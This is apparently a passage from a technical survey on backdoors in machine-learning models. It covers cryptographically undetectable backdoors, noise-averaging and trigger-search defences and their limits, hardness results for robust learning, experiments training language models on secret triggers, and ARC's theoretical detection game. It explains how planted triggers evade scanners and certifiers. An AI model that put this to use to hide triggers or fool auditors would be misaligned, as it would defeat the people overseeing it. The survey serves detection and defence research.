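"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" says that a trainer can add a backdoor even when the honest training algorithm produces networks without adversarial examples. This is clearly true of the signature construction, which works with any classifier. In the Fourier-feature construction, robust training of the output weights does not remove the backdoor, because the key reverses the sign of every hidden unit. But the honest Fourier network may not be robust to changes as large as the key. The average similarity between the hidden units' values at two inputs a distance $r$ apart falls off as $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$, which is below 1% at $r=0.5$. The key's length is twice the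 square root of the number of input values it changes, so it is at least 2. Even a random shift of that length leaves the hidden values unrelated to the original ones. Unless the shifted input lands near other training data, the honest network's answer is then close to random. Anyone could find an adversarial example of this size in a few tries, so the key's advantage is that it works on virtually every input.

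Making a backdoored input also requires a secret key, whereas anyone with access to an ordinary network can look for adversarial examples. With signatures, the key is needed as long as it stays private, but with Fourier features, it is no longer needed once one altered input leaks together with its original. Even without the key, an outsider can still attack a backdoored image classifier using its natural adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a backdoor that observers cannot copy, which requires only that seeing backdoored inputs does not make adversarial examples easier to find.

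In verified training, the client demands a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data. The signature backdoor would fail this check, because the honest algorithm does not add a signature circuit. The Fourier backdoor would pass, because the trainer tampered only with the random numbers. The client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers or by having several parties generate them jointly. Unlike these backdoors, natural adversarial examples remain even with these precautions, because honest training with untampered random numbers produces them.

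Goldwasser and colleagues say that their backdoors need much smaller perturbations than natural adversarial examples do, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ compared with about $\sqrt d$ for an input with $d$ values. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive exponent, not a perturbation budget. The $\sqrt d$ comes from a geometric argument that random inputs are likely to lie within about this distance of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. It is an upper limit, and much smaller changes often fool trained networks. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, which is the length of a completely white image when colour values run from 0 to 1. Ilyas and colleagues reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero with changes of length 0.5.

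The figure of $d^{\varepsilon}$ is also misleading for networks of practical size. In the Fourier construction, the lattice problem has as many dimensions as the key has non-zero values. With 10,000 input values and an exponent of 1/4, the key changes only ten values. Lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy, so the proof gives no protection. Signatures can be smaller in practice. For example, an attacker could write a 2,048-bit signature into the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image without changing any colour value by more than 1/255, and the whole change would have a length of at most about 0.18. That is smaller than 0.5, but Crawford and colleagues also found natural adversarial examples at 1/255.

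### Certifying that a network is robust

Undetectable backdoors make it harder to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. Suppose a training algorithm returned perfectly robust networks, and someone devised an undetectable backdoor for it. The honestly trained networks would have no adversarial examples, but every input to a backdoored network would have one. An efficient certifier that accepts the honestly trained networks would accept the backdoored ones almost as often, so its certificates would be worthless. To avoid ever accepting a network with adversarial examples, an efficient certifier would have to reject nearly all the honestly trained ones too.

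Goldwasser and colleagues say this reasoning holds for any conceivable robust learning algorithm. The signature construction supports that claim for certifiers that only query the network. For certifiers that read the weights, the argument requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for the particular algorithm, which may not exist. If an algorithm returned each network with a proof of robustness that anyone could check efficiently, the check would expose a backdoored network, because it could have no valid proof. The result is therefore an obstacle to certifying some kinds of network, but it does not show that certification is impossible in general.

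### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

A user who can't find a backdoor can still try to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to many copies of the input, running the classifier on each copy and averaging the answers:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\left[h(x+t)\right]$$

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averaged classifier satisfies

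$$\left|\bar h(x)-\bar h(y)\right|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\lVert x-y\rVert$$

The noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover almost the same region, so the classifier's average outputs over them are almost equal. This holds for any classifier, including one that an attacker designed, and the user does not need to know whether it has a backdoor.

The averaging also blurs real distinctions between inputs. If the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over a region, the average error grows by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. Users can measure the actual loss of accuracy on test data. Averaging also takes many runs of the classifier. About 1,060 runs per input are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, according to the bound in the paper's proof.

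The signature in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image is a perturbation of length 0.18. To guarantee that it moves the averaged output by no more than 0.5, the theorem requires $\sigma$ to be about 1.4, which is more than the full range of colour values. The theorem's constant is loose, but an exact calculation still gives about 0.28, which is heavy noise for a small photograph. In practice, much less noise would disable a simple signature backdoor, because one wrong bit makes a signature invalid. But the attacker can add an error-correcting code so the network can recover the signature from a damaged copy. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to choose $\sigma$ well above the size of the backdoor's perturbation, and that an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger perturbation.

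Averaging does not work at all against the Fourier key. The key flips the answer on virtually every input, including the noisy copies, so $h(x+k+t)=-h(x+t)$ for nearly every noise vector $t$. The averages therefore have opposite signs, with $\bar h(x+k)\approx-\bar h(x)$. More noise brings both averages closer to zero but never gives them the same sign. Enough noise to make the key's effect on the output small also makes the classifier useless on every input.

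### Trigger searches that succeed on clean networks

In practice, defenders often examine a finished network by searching for a trigger. To look for a patch, a scanning tool keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$. The altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and a value of 1 replaces it. The search looks for the smallest mask that makes the network give most images the same wrong label. If a small enough patch works, the tool reports a backdoor.

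Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, ran such searches on 56 downloaded networks that others had trained in the ordinary way. They extended the method to other kinds of trigger, such as colour filters and patterns that vary from image to image. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than planted triggers of the same kind. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every network. The best of three existing scanners, all designed for planted backdoors, found 65.

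Tao and colleagues found a naturally arising trigger in VGG16, a standard image classifier. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made the network give the same wrong label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, while the planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%, so a small trigger is not evidence of an attacker. They also found triggers in language models. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the answer for 90% of the test reviews.

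The total of 315 includes very different kinds of triggers. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, patches that worked for all classes succeeded on 88% of images on average. Triggers that replaced half of the image with part of another succeeded 99.95% of the time, which is unsurprising because the altered picture shows two objects. Slightly warping the image succeeded only 31.5% of the time, and Tao and colleagues conclude that this planted trigger has no natural counterpart.

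They traced natural triggers mainly to the training data. Triggers built to fool three CIFAR-10 networks also worked on five others with different architectures, in most cases on more than 70% of images. Retraining one network on patches found by the search reduced the patches' success rate from 95% to 27%, but the half-image triggers still worked every time. The retraining also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 93.1% to 91.0%.

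False alarms also occurred in TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA in which several teams built backdoor detectors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that, in nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the networks that the organisers knew to be clean were flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These networks tended to have undergone stronger adversarial training, though not in every round. The false alarms alone do not prove that the networks contained natural triggers, because the detectors may have performed poorly on unfamiliar training methods or data.

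A trigger search can therefore show that a network is exploitable without showing that anyone planted the weakness. A failed search also doesn't show that a network is free of backdoors. Searching for one fixed patch cannot reveal a signature backdoor, because every input needs its own signature. The Fourier key is a fixed pattern, but any efficient search must succeed about equally often on honest and backdoored networks, because otherwise it could tell them apart, which no efficient test can do.

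Training data have a similar ambiguity. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They pasted hats, which are ordinary objects, onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the correct labels unchanged. A network trained on this set was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. Tennis balls work as a trigger without any change to the training set, because adding one to a picture can make the network answer "tennis ball". Existing defences assume, for instance, that a trigger is small or that poisoned images have unusual activations, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which adding one more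 example changes the trained model's output most. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

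## Learning tasks where a robust classifier exists but cannot be found efficiently

An undetectable backdoor needs a dishonest trainer who builds a computationally hard problem into the network, but a hard problem could also keep an honest learner from finding a robust classifier. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, suggest that this may be why adversarial examples exist. They list four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

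A shortage of data is probably not what keeps a learner from finding a robust classifier. If a robust classifier is among a known set of candidates, a learner can test each candidate on the worst perturbations of the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. The number of examples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from two candidates to $2^{1000}$ multiplies the number of examples by about 1,000. But no computer could test $2^{1000}$ candidates, so a learner can have enough data and still be unable to find the robust classifier.

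### Secret directions and an easy clue

Bubeck and colleagues construct a two-class task where a robust classifier exists but cannot be found efficiently. Each input has $d+1$ numbers. The first is 0 for one class and a small constant ρ for the other. The remaining $d$ numbers look like Gaussian noise, except along a set of secret directions, where each class has its own distribution.

A simplified version shows how the classes can differ and still look alike. Along each secret direction, class A takes the values −1 and +1 equally often. Class B is 0 two thirds of the time and −1.73 or +1.73 one sixth of the time each. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0 along each direction, like the standard normal distribution, but a value from one is at least 0.73 from any value of the other. With 100 secret directions, any two inputs from different classes are therefore at least 7.3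 apart, and someone who knows the directions can classify an input correctly after any change to it shorter than 3.6.

Ordinary training will find the clue, because a linear classifier that reads it makes no errors on clean data. The clue is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful but non-robust feature. An attacker can erase it just by shifting the first number by ρ, so a learner who wants to withstand this attack must find the secret directions.

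The proof that finding a robust classifier is hard applies to learners in the statistical query model. Such a learner has no access to individual examples. Each query returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent can be run this way because a gradient is an average over examples, and so can most other standard methods. In high dimensions there are exponentially many sets of secret directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and any one query can distinguish only a tiny fraction of them from noise. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are far more precise than real data allow (a precision of one in a million already requires about a trillion examples).

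In the simplified version, a learner could succeed by measuring fourth moments, where class A differs from the normal distribution. In 1,000 dimensions, there are about 42 billion fourth-order averages to check. The real construction matches more moments as $d$ grows, which makes this approach infeasible too. The Fourier-feature backdoor hides its tampered weights in a similar way.

The result has two main limits. The robust classifier withstands changes of a large constant length, or nearly $\sqrt{\log d}$ with a weaker hardness guarantee, but these are small compared with the inputs, which have length around $\sqrt d$. The proof also doesn't cover algorithms outside the statistical query model, such as nearest-neighbour classification, although Bubeck and colleagues expect those to fail too. They think the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data.

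### A secret function inside an error-correcting code

Cryptographic assumptions can extend the hardness to every efficient learner. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) first did this in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. But Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that the efficient robust classifier for that task withstands only a constant number of changed bits, however long the input. They design tasks whose robust classifiers withstand much larger changes.

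Their main ingredient is a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which turns an input $x$ into a single bit using a secret key $k$. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the answers from coin flips, even after seeing many of them. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. The two classes are

$$\text{class 0: } \big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,F_k(x))\big) \qquad \text{class 1: } \big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,1-F_k(x))\big)$$

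Encode adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover the message after an attacker changes some of the bits. The bit in front is again an easy clue.

Suppose $x$ is 101 and the key is 110. As a stand-in for a real pseudorandom function, let $F_k(x)$ be 1 if $x$ has an odd number of ones in the positions where the key has a one. Here $x$ has a one in only the first of those two positions, so $F_k(x)=1$. The class 0 message is 1011 and the class 1 message is 1010. Encoding repeats every bit five times, which gives 20 bits plus the clue.

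If an attacker always sets the clue to 0, a classifier that uses the clue outputs class 0 every time and is wrong on half the inputs. Someone with the key ignores the clue. They take the majority bit in each group of five to recover 1011, calculate that $F_k(101)=1$, and see that this matches the last bit, so the input belongs to class 0. To mislead them, the attacker would have to change at least three of the 20 bits.

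A learner without the key has to predict $F_k$ for values of $x$ outside the training data. This is easy in the example, because three well-chosen inputs reveal the key. With a real pseudorandom function and long inputs, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing. With a better code than simple repetition, a classifier with the key can withstand changes to an eighth of all the bits. The learner lacks only the key, and the attack is obvious.

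Degwekar and colleagues also replace $F_k$ with a function that no efficient program can compute better than by guessing. Then no efficient robust classifier exists, although a slow one does. This version needs no cryptographic assumption, because a randomly chosen function is hard enough to compute.

They regard another of their tasks as more natural. One class is the codewords of a random linear code, and the other is the same codewords with every bit flipped. From clean examples, a learner can quickly learn to separate the classes and even to generate new examples. Once an attacker flips some bits at random, separating the classes requires solving a noisy decoding problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Someone who built the code with a hidden shortcut can still classify inputs of $m$ bits after about $\sqrt m$ changes.

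### Cryptography from a failure to learn

To judge whether such tasks occur outside theory, Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient learner can find one, the task can be used to build a one-way function, which is enough for secret-key encryption.

The proof compares the two classes of examples after the attacker has altered them. A robust classifier still separates them, so they hardly overlap. But no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, because such an algorithm would be a successful robust learner. Earlier work had shown how to build a one-way function from any two sources of data that differ this much but cannot be distinguished efficiently. Under some further conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves a related result, that every task where an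 attacker's inputs can fool every efficient defender implies a cryptographic primitive.

Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying images produced cryptography. They therefore suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is probably an efficient way to find it. This is the most hopeful of the four explanations Bubeck and colleagues listed.

The converse gives limited support for this optimism, because it applies only when one efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. But the best robust image classifiers still classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, and attackers usually compute their perturbations for one particular network. A computational obstacle that kept robust accuracy at 75% instead of 95% could fall outside the theorem, and would then have no surprising consequences for cryptography.

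Image classifiers are partly robust, which is also evidence against treating the constructed tasks as a model of learning from photographs. In those tasks, an efficient learner gets nothing from the robust part of the input, whereas networks do learn robust features from photographs. Computational limits may still explain part of the remaining gap in robustness, but the constructions don't show that they do.

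### Adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find

Computational limits can also work against the attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with any classifier $h$ that has adversarial examples and change the task so that nobody can find them efficiently. Whenever the task produces an input $x$, it also produces a new pair of signature keys. It signs $x$ with the private key and attaches the signature $\sigma$ and the public key $vk$, which it protects with an error-correcting code. The new classifier is

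$$h'(x,\sigma,[vk])=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } x \text{ under } vk\\ \text{"tampered"} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $[vk]$ is the encoded public key. An attacker wins by getting a wrong label, but not by getting the answer "tampered".

If the attacker changes $x$, the old signature no longer fits, and forging a new one is infeasible. The attacker could instead substitute a public key whose private key they know, but because of the code, this requires changing a fixed fraction of the encoded key's bits, more than they are allowed to change. Efficient attackers therefore cannot raise the error rate above the original classifier's ordinary rate. An attacker with unlimited computing power can alter $x$ and try every possible signature until one is valid. With 256-bit signatures, this changes at most 256 more bits, so adversarial examples exist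 close to the original inputs, but finding one could take $2^{256}$ attempts.

The classifier's code contains no secret, so reading it doesn't help. Unlike in the signature backdoor, nobody has to keep a private key, because the keys are needed only to make the inputs. Once the keys are gone, even the task's designer cannot produce a trigger.

Garg and colleagues have another version for classifiers that must always give a label. Inputs of class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs of class 0 carry copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 without damaging every copy, which takes too many changes, and turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one, and so succeeds on the half of inputs that belong to class 0.

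Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Searching for an adversarial example is a puzzle whose solution can be checked quickly. If attackers with unlimited computing power succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then one can generate puzzles that almost always have solutions but that efficient algorithms almost never solve. They leave open whether this kind of hardness is enough to build one-way functions, and whether natural problems such as image classification can have it.

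A trigger that cannot be found is thus consistent with theory, but in this task the designer supplies the cryptography by attaching a signature to every input, which photographs do not have. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) also relies on a specially designed network, which it proposes as a cryptographic hash function. Different inputs to this network can give the same output, but such pairs appear to be hard to find.

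Ordinary adversarial examples are not hidden in this way, since a few gradient steps usually find one. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) cites a 2021 result that a single gradient step finds them even in untrained, random two-layer networks. This is consistent with the tasks of Bubeck, Degwekar and their colleagues, where the attack is also easy and only the robust classifier is hard to find. Trained networks may still have other triggers that gradient search misses, because researchers know only the adversarial examples that their searches have found. One way to investigate this is to ask whether gradient descent can build cryptographic functions at all.

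### Whether gradient descent can learn cryptographic functions

Networks can compute such functions. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), circuits with five layers of majority gates, which are simple artificial neurons, can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain large numbers is hard. Under the same assumption, therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn all such circuits from examples, even if it chooses the inputs itself.

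Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient training run can install it as a backdoor through labels alone. Suppose an attacker labels training inputs by a secret rule, and the trained network follows that rule on new inputs. The training run has then learned the rule from examples, so anyone with equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and get a network that follows it too. The argument does not apply to the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because there the trainer adds a circuit or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

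Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by its own secret whole number, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one multiplier was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended on a single secret position. In the hard version, all 16 multipliers were random. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed reply to triggers, and the defender trained a model on the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the range across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers.

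| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| 16 random multipliers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing gives 50%. With random multipliers, the models memorised most of their training labels but learned nothing that carried over to new lists. Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment mainly shows a limit of gradient descent. Larger training sets might change the result.

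Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other algorithms learn easily, so its failure is not by itself a sign of cryptographic hardness. The worked example replaces $F_k$ with a parity function, whose key can be recovered from a few examples with simple algebra. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a slightly randomised gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above some minimal size. Earlier proofs had shown only that some parity must be hard for each algorithm.

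Researchers who try to break cryptography with neural networks have succeeded mainly on weakened or non-cryptographic systems:

- Learning With Errors, a problem behind much quantum-resistant encryption, asks for a secret list of numbers from noisy sums. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) reports that transformers can recover secrets with more non-zero entries than before, but these attacks still target small secrets that consist mostly of zeros.
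- Neural networks have had partial success against ciphers with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard versions. The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) found no success against properly implemented modern ciphers such as AES.
- Transformers can learn linear congruential generators, which produce random-looking numbers by a simple formula, with moduli up to $2^{32}$, according to *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025). For a harder but still non-cryptographic family, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) found that quadrupling the modulus doubles how many numbers the network must see before it predicts well.

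These results make it unlikely that ordinary training would pick up a cryptographic rule from its data, but they don't guarantee that every hidden mechanism is easy to find. Kaneko's defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which nobody has for a mechanism that no one has noticed. Kaneko also separates reconstructing a rule from finding a single trigger, and the argument covers only reconstruction.

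A network's behaviour depends on its random starting weights as well as its labels, so a trigger could in principle come from those weights. In the Fourier-feature backdoor, however, an attacker has to choose the random weights deliberately to create the trigger. Honest training is not known to have produced such a trigger by chance, but one could go unnoticed if no efficient search can find it.

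## Detecting a random trigger: the game studied by the Alignment Research Center

Even if no efficient search of a finished network can find a trigger, the defender may still be able to detect it at run time, when someone uses it. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) modeled run-time detection as a game and proved under what conditions the defender can win. Most earlier theory dealt with poisoned training data, but in this game the attacker may alter the model in any way.

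### The moves of the game

The game uses a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. The class could contain, for example, every network of a certain architecture that answers a yes-or-no question. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
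3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.

The altered function has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\right]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$$

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the two functions may differ, not a perturbation budget. The defender gets a full description of one of the two functions, without being told which, and can draw as many random inputs from $\mathcal D$ as it likes. It wins if it accepts the original function, rejects the altered one, or if the attacker breaks either condition. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time.

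### Why chance has to draw the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on only a few inputs, call one the original, and use one of those inputs as the trigger. They could just as well have called the other one the original, so the defender would have no basis for rejecting one function and accepting the other.

A random trigger is not enough to make a backdoor detectable if the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that each return 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else. If inputs are 20 bits long, there are about a million of them, all equally likely. An attacker who knows the trigger can choose the original function whose special input is the trigger, then replace it with one that has a different, random special input. This removes a backdoor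 instead of adding one, and the two functions differ on only two inputs. Whichever function the defender receives, its special input is random, and the defender also gets an unrelated input on which the function almost certainly returns 0. The defender therefore can't do better than guess.

In the actual game the attacker chooses $f$ first, so the random trigger is almost never the special input of $f$. The attacker then has to make the trigger the special input of $f^*$ to change the answer there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, and will almost always be right.

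### Retraining copies and taking a vote

The general result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number $d$ such that, for some set of $d$ inputs, the class contains a function for every possible way of labelling them. The class with one special input has a VC dimension of 1, because no function in it returns 1 on two different inputs. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights.

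Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that a learner given $m-1$ random labelled examples of a function from the class can predict its value on a new random input with an error rate of at most $d/m$. The defender can use this to estimate the original function's value on a suspicious input. It draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, trains a copy on them, and evaluates the copy on the suspicious input. If the copy and the received function give different values, the input may be a trigger.

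The altered function may have supplied the labels, so the sample may include altered answers. The probability that a sample of $q$ inputs includes one on which the two functions differ is at most $q\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, this probability is at most 20% with 20,000 examples. With 500,000 examples it could be about 99%, and the copy might learn the altered answer. The defender therefore has to keep the sample small, even though a larger one would make the copy more accurate.

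The defender therefore trains many copies on separate samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples each and takes a majority vote. The majority is right if fewer than a quarter of the copies go wrong because of contamination and fewer than a quarter because of ordinary prediction errors. With $r$ copies, the chance that contamination affects a quarter or more of them is at most $e^{-r/200}$, or about 1 in 22,000 for 2,000 copies.

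The limit on ordinary prediction errors holds only on average over random inputs. It applies to the trigger because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input that nearly every copy of the original function gets wrong.

The table gives the resulting guarantees for a class of VC dimension 10, assuming that the defender trains enough copies.

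| Share ε of inputs that may differ | Examples per copy | Error bound for an uncontaminated copy | Win rate guaranteed by voting | Upper limit for any defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 98.5% | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 48% | 50% (guessing) | 95.5% |

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes ten inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives nine of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, and puts the remaining probability on the tenth. The original function labels the nine rare inputs at random. If the trigger is one of these nine, the attacker flips only its label. The new labels are just as random as the old ones, so the defender can only guess. This happens with probability $9\varepsilon$, and the defender then loses half the time,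 so at $\varepsilon = 1/9$ no defender can do better than guessing.

In general, a defender who uses voting wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and the attack limits every defender to a winning probability of at most $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as this bound is at least one half. An unbounded defender can therefore win almost every game if and only if ε is small compared with $1/d$.

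For a class of neural networks with a VC dimension of a million, a 99% guarantee requires that the functions differ on no more than about 1 in 1.5 billion inputs, and each copy needs about 300 million examples. The 1994 prediction method also takes exponential time, so the theorem shows that the defender has enough information to win but doesn't give a practical detector.

Christiano and colleagues have a second method that requires no retraining. It draws one function at random from the neighbourhood of the function received, with probability proportional to $e^{-m\cdot\text{distance}}$, where distance is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ. The defender rejects if the drawn function gives a different answer on the suspicious input. Since $f$ and $f^*$ are at most ε apart, switching between them changes the probability of drawing any particular function by a factor of at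 most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. The guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than for voting. For a real network, a defender might approximate the neighbourhood by adding random noise to the weights, which would take much less compute than training thousands of copies.

### Defenders with limited computing time

An efficient defender must run in time polynomial in the input length and in $1/\delta$, where δ is the allowed chance of losing. The attacker must keep ε below a correspondingly small limit. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to train the copies and take the same vote. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. For a 99% win rate, the proof uses 922 copies.

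The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues use this random function to build a class of $2^n$ functions with unrelated random outputs. No efficient learner can predict such a function. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ and the defender can accept every time. In a less trivial version, each function's description may also list one input with an exceptional answer. The attacker can then insert a trigger, but the defender can check whether the description lists the suspicious input as the exception.

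For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can compute anything a neural network of similar size can, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build it under well-studied assumptions.

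The attacker's original function is a scrambled circuit that computes a pseudorandom function with a secret key. After the trigger is drawn at random, the attacker "punctures" the key by replacing it with one that gives the correct output on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the output there. The altered circuit returns a hard-coded wrong answer on the trigger and uses the punctured key on all other inputs. The attacker then scrambles this circuit too.

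The proof that the defender fails uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the correct answer for the trigger written into it. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so the scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the altered circuit only in the bit for the trigger, and the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The defender therefore can't tell the third circuit from the altered one, and so can't tell the original from the altered one.

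The two functions differ on a single input out of $2^n$, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. Christiano and colleagues compare this with work by Bubeck, Garg and their colleagues on adversarial examples, where defence is also possible in principle but computationally hard. A defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the function's output.

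Kaneko argues that obfuscation is not a barrier to defence when a backdoor enters only through the labels of training data. That argument assumes the defender has many labelled examples, but ARC's defender has one unlabelled input.

Kaneko also tested whether a defender could get such labels from the poisoned model, using a trigger-search tool called Piccolo to propose inputs. When the trigger was one or two strings of text, these labels worked as well as the true ones. When the trigger required ten strings at once, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

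### Reading the depth of a decision tree

Decision trees have a much faster defence. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf holding the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, where depth is the number of different bits tested on the way. The defender follows the suspicious input through the tree and rejects it if the leaf is too deep.

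Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win 99% of games. It rejects an input if the chance of a random input reaching the same leaf is at most 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which means the leaf is at a depth of at least 17. In the original tree, all such leaves together receive at most 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1% of random inputs, so false alarms are rare.

An altered tree can't avoid the test. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees, so these inputs can make up at most a share ε of the total. Their share is at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$, where $k$ and $k^*$ are the depths of the two leaves. The theorem requires ε to be below 1 in 10 billion here, so the depths must add up to at least 34. The trigger is a random input for the original tree, so its depth there is at most 16 with 99% probability. In that case, its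 depth in the altered tree is at least 18, which is over the threshold.

This method needs no training examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it analyses how the function computes its answer. However, the method requires uniformly distributed inputs.

A similar check on other kinds of function could miss the backdoor. For Boolean formulas, the defender might look for a gate that receives a combination of values it would almost never receive on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With 21 input bits, it behaves like "bit 20 and bit 21" on all but one of the roughly two million inputs, yet every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a logically equivalent form reveals a part that is active on only about one input in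 a million. In the original formula, this rare mechanism is spread over gates that each look normal. A detector that checks individual neurons could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

Christiano and colleagues have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

### Natural adversarial examples in the game

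Christiano and colleagues note the parallel between adversarial examples and triggers but do not apply their theorems to a cleanly trained network. The definition and the experiments on transfer suggest that the theorems do not hold for such a network.

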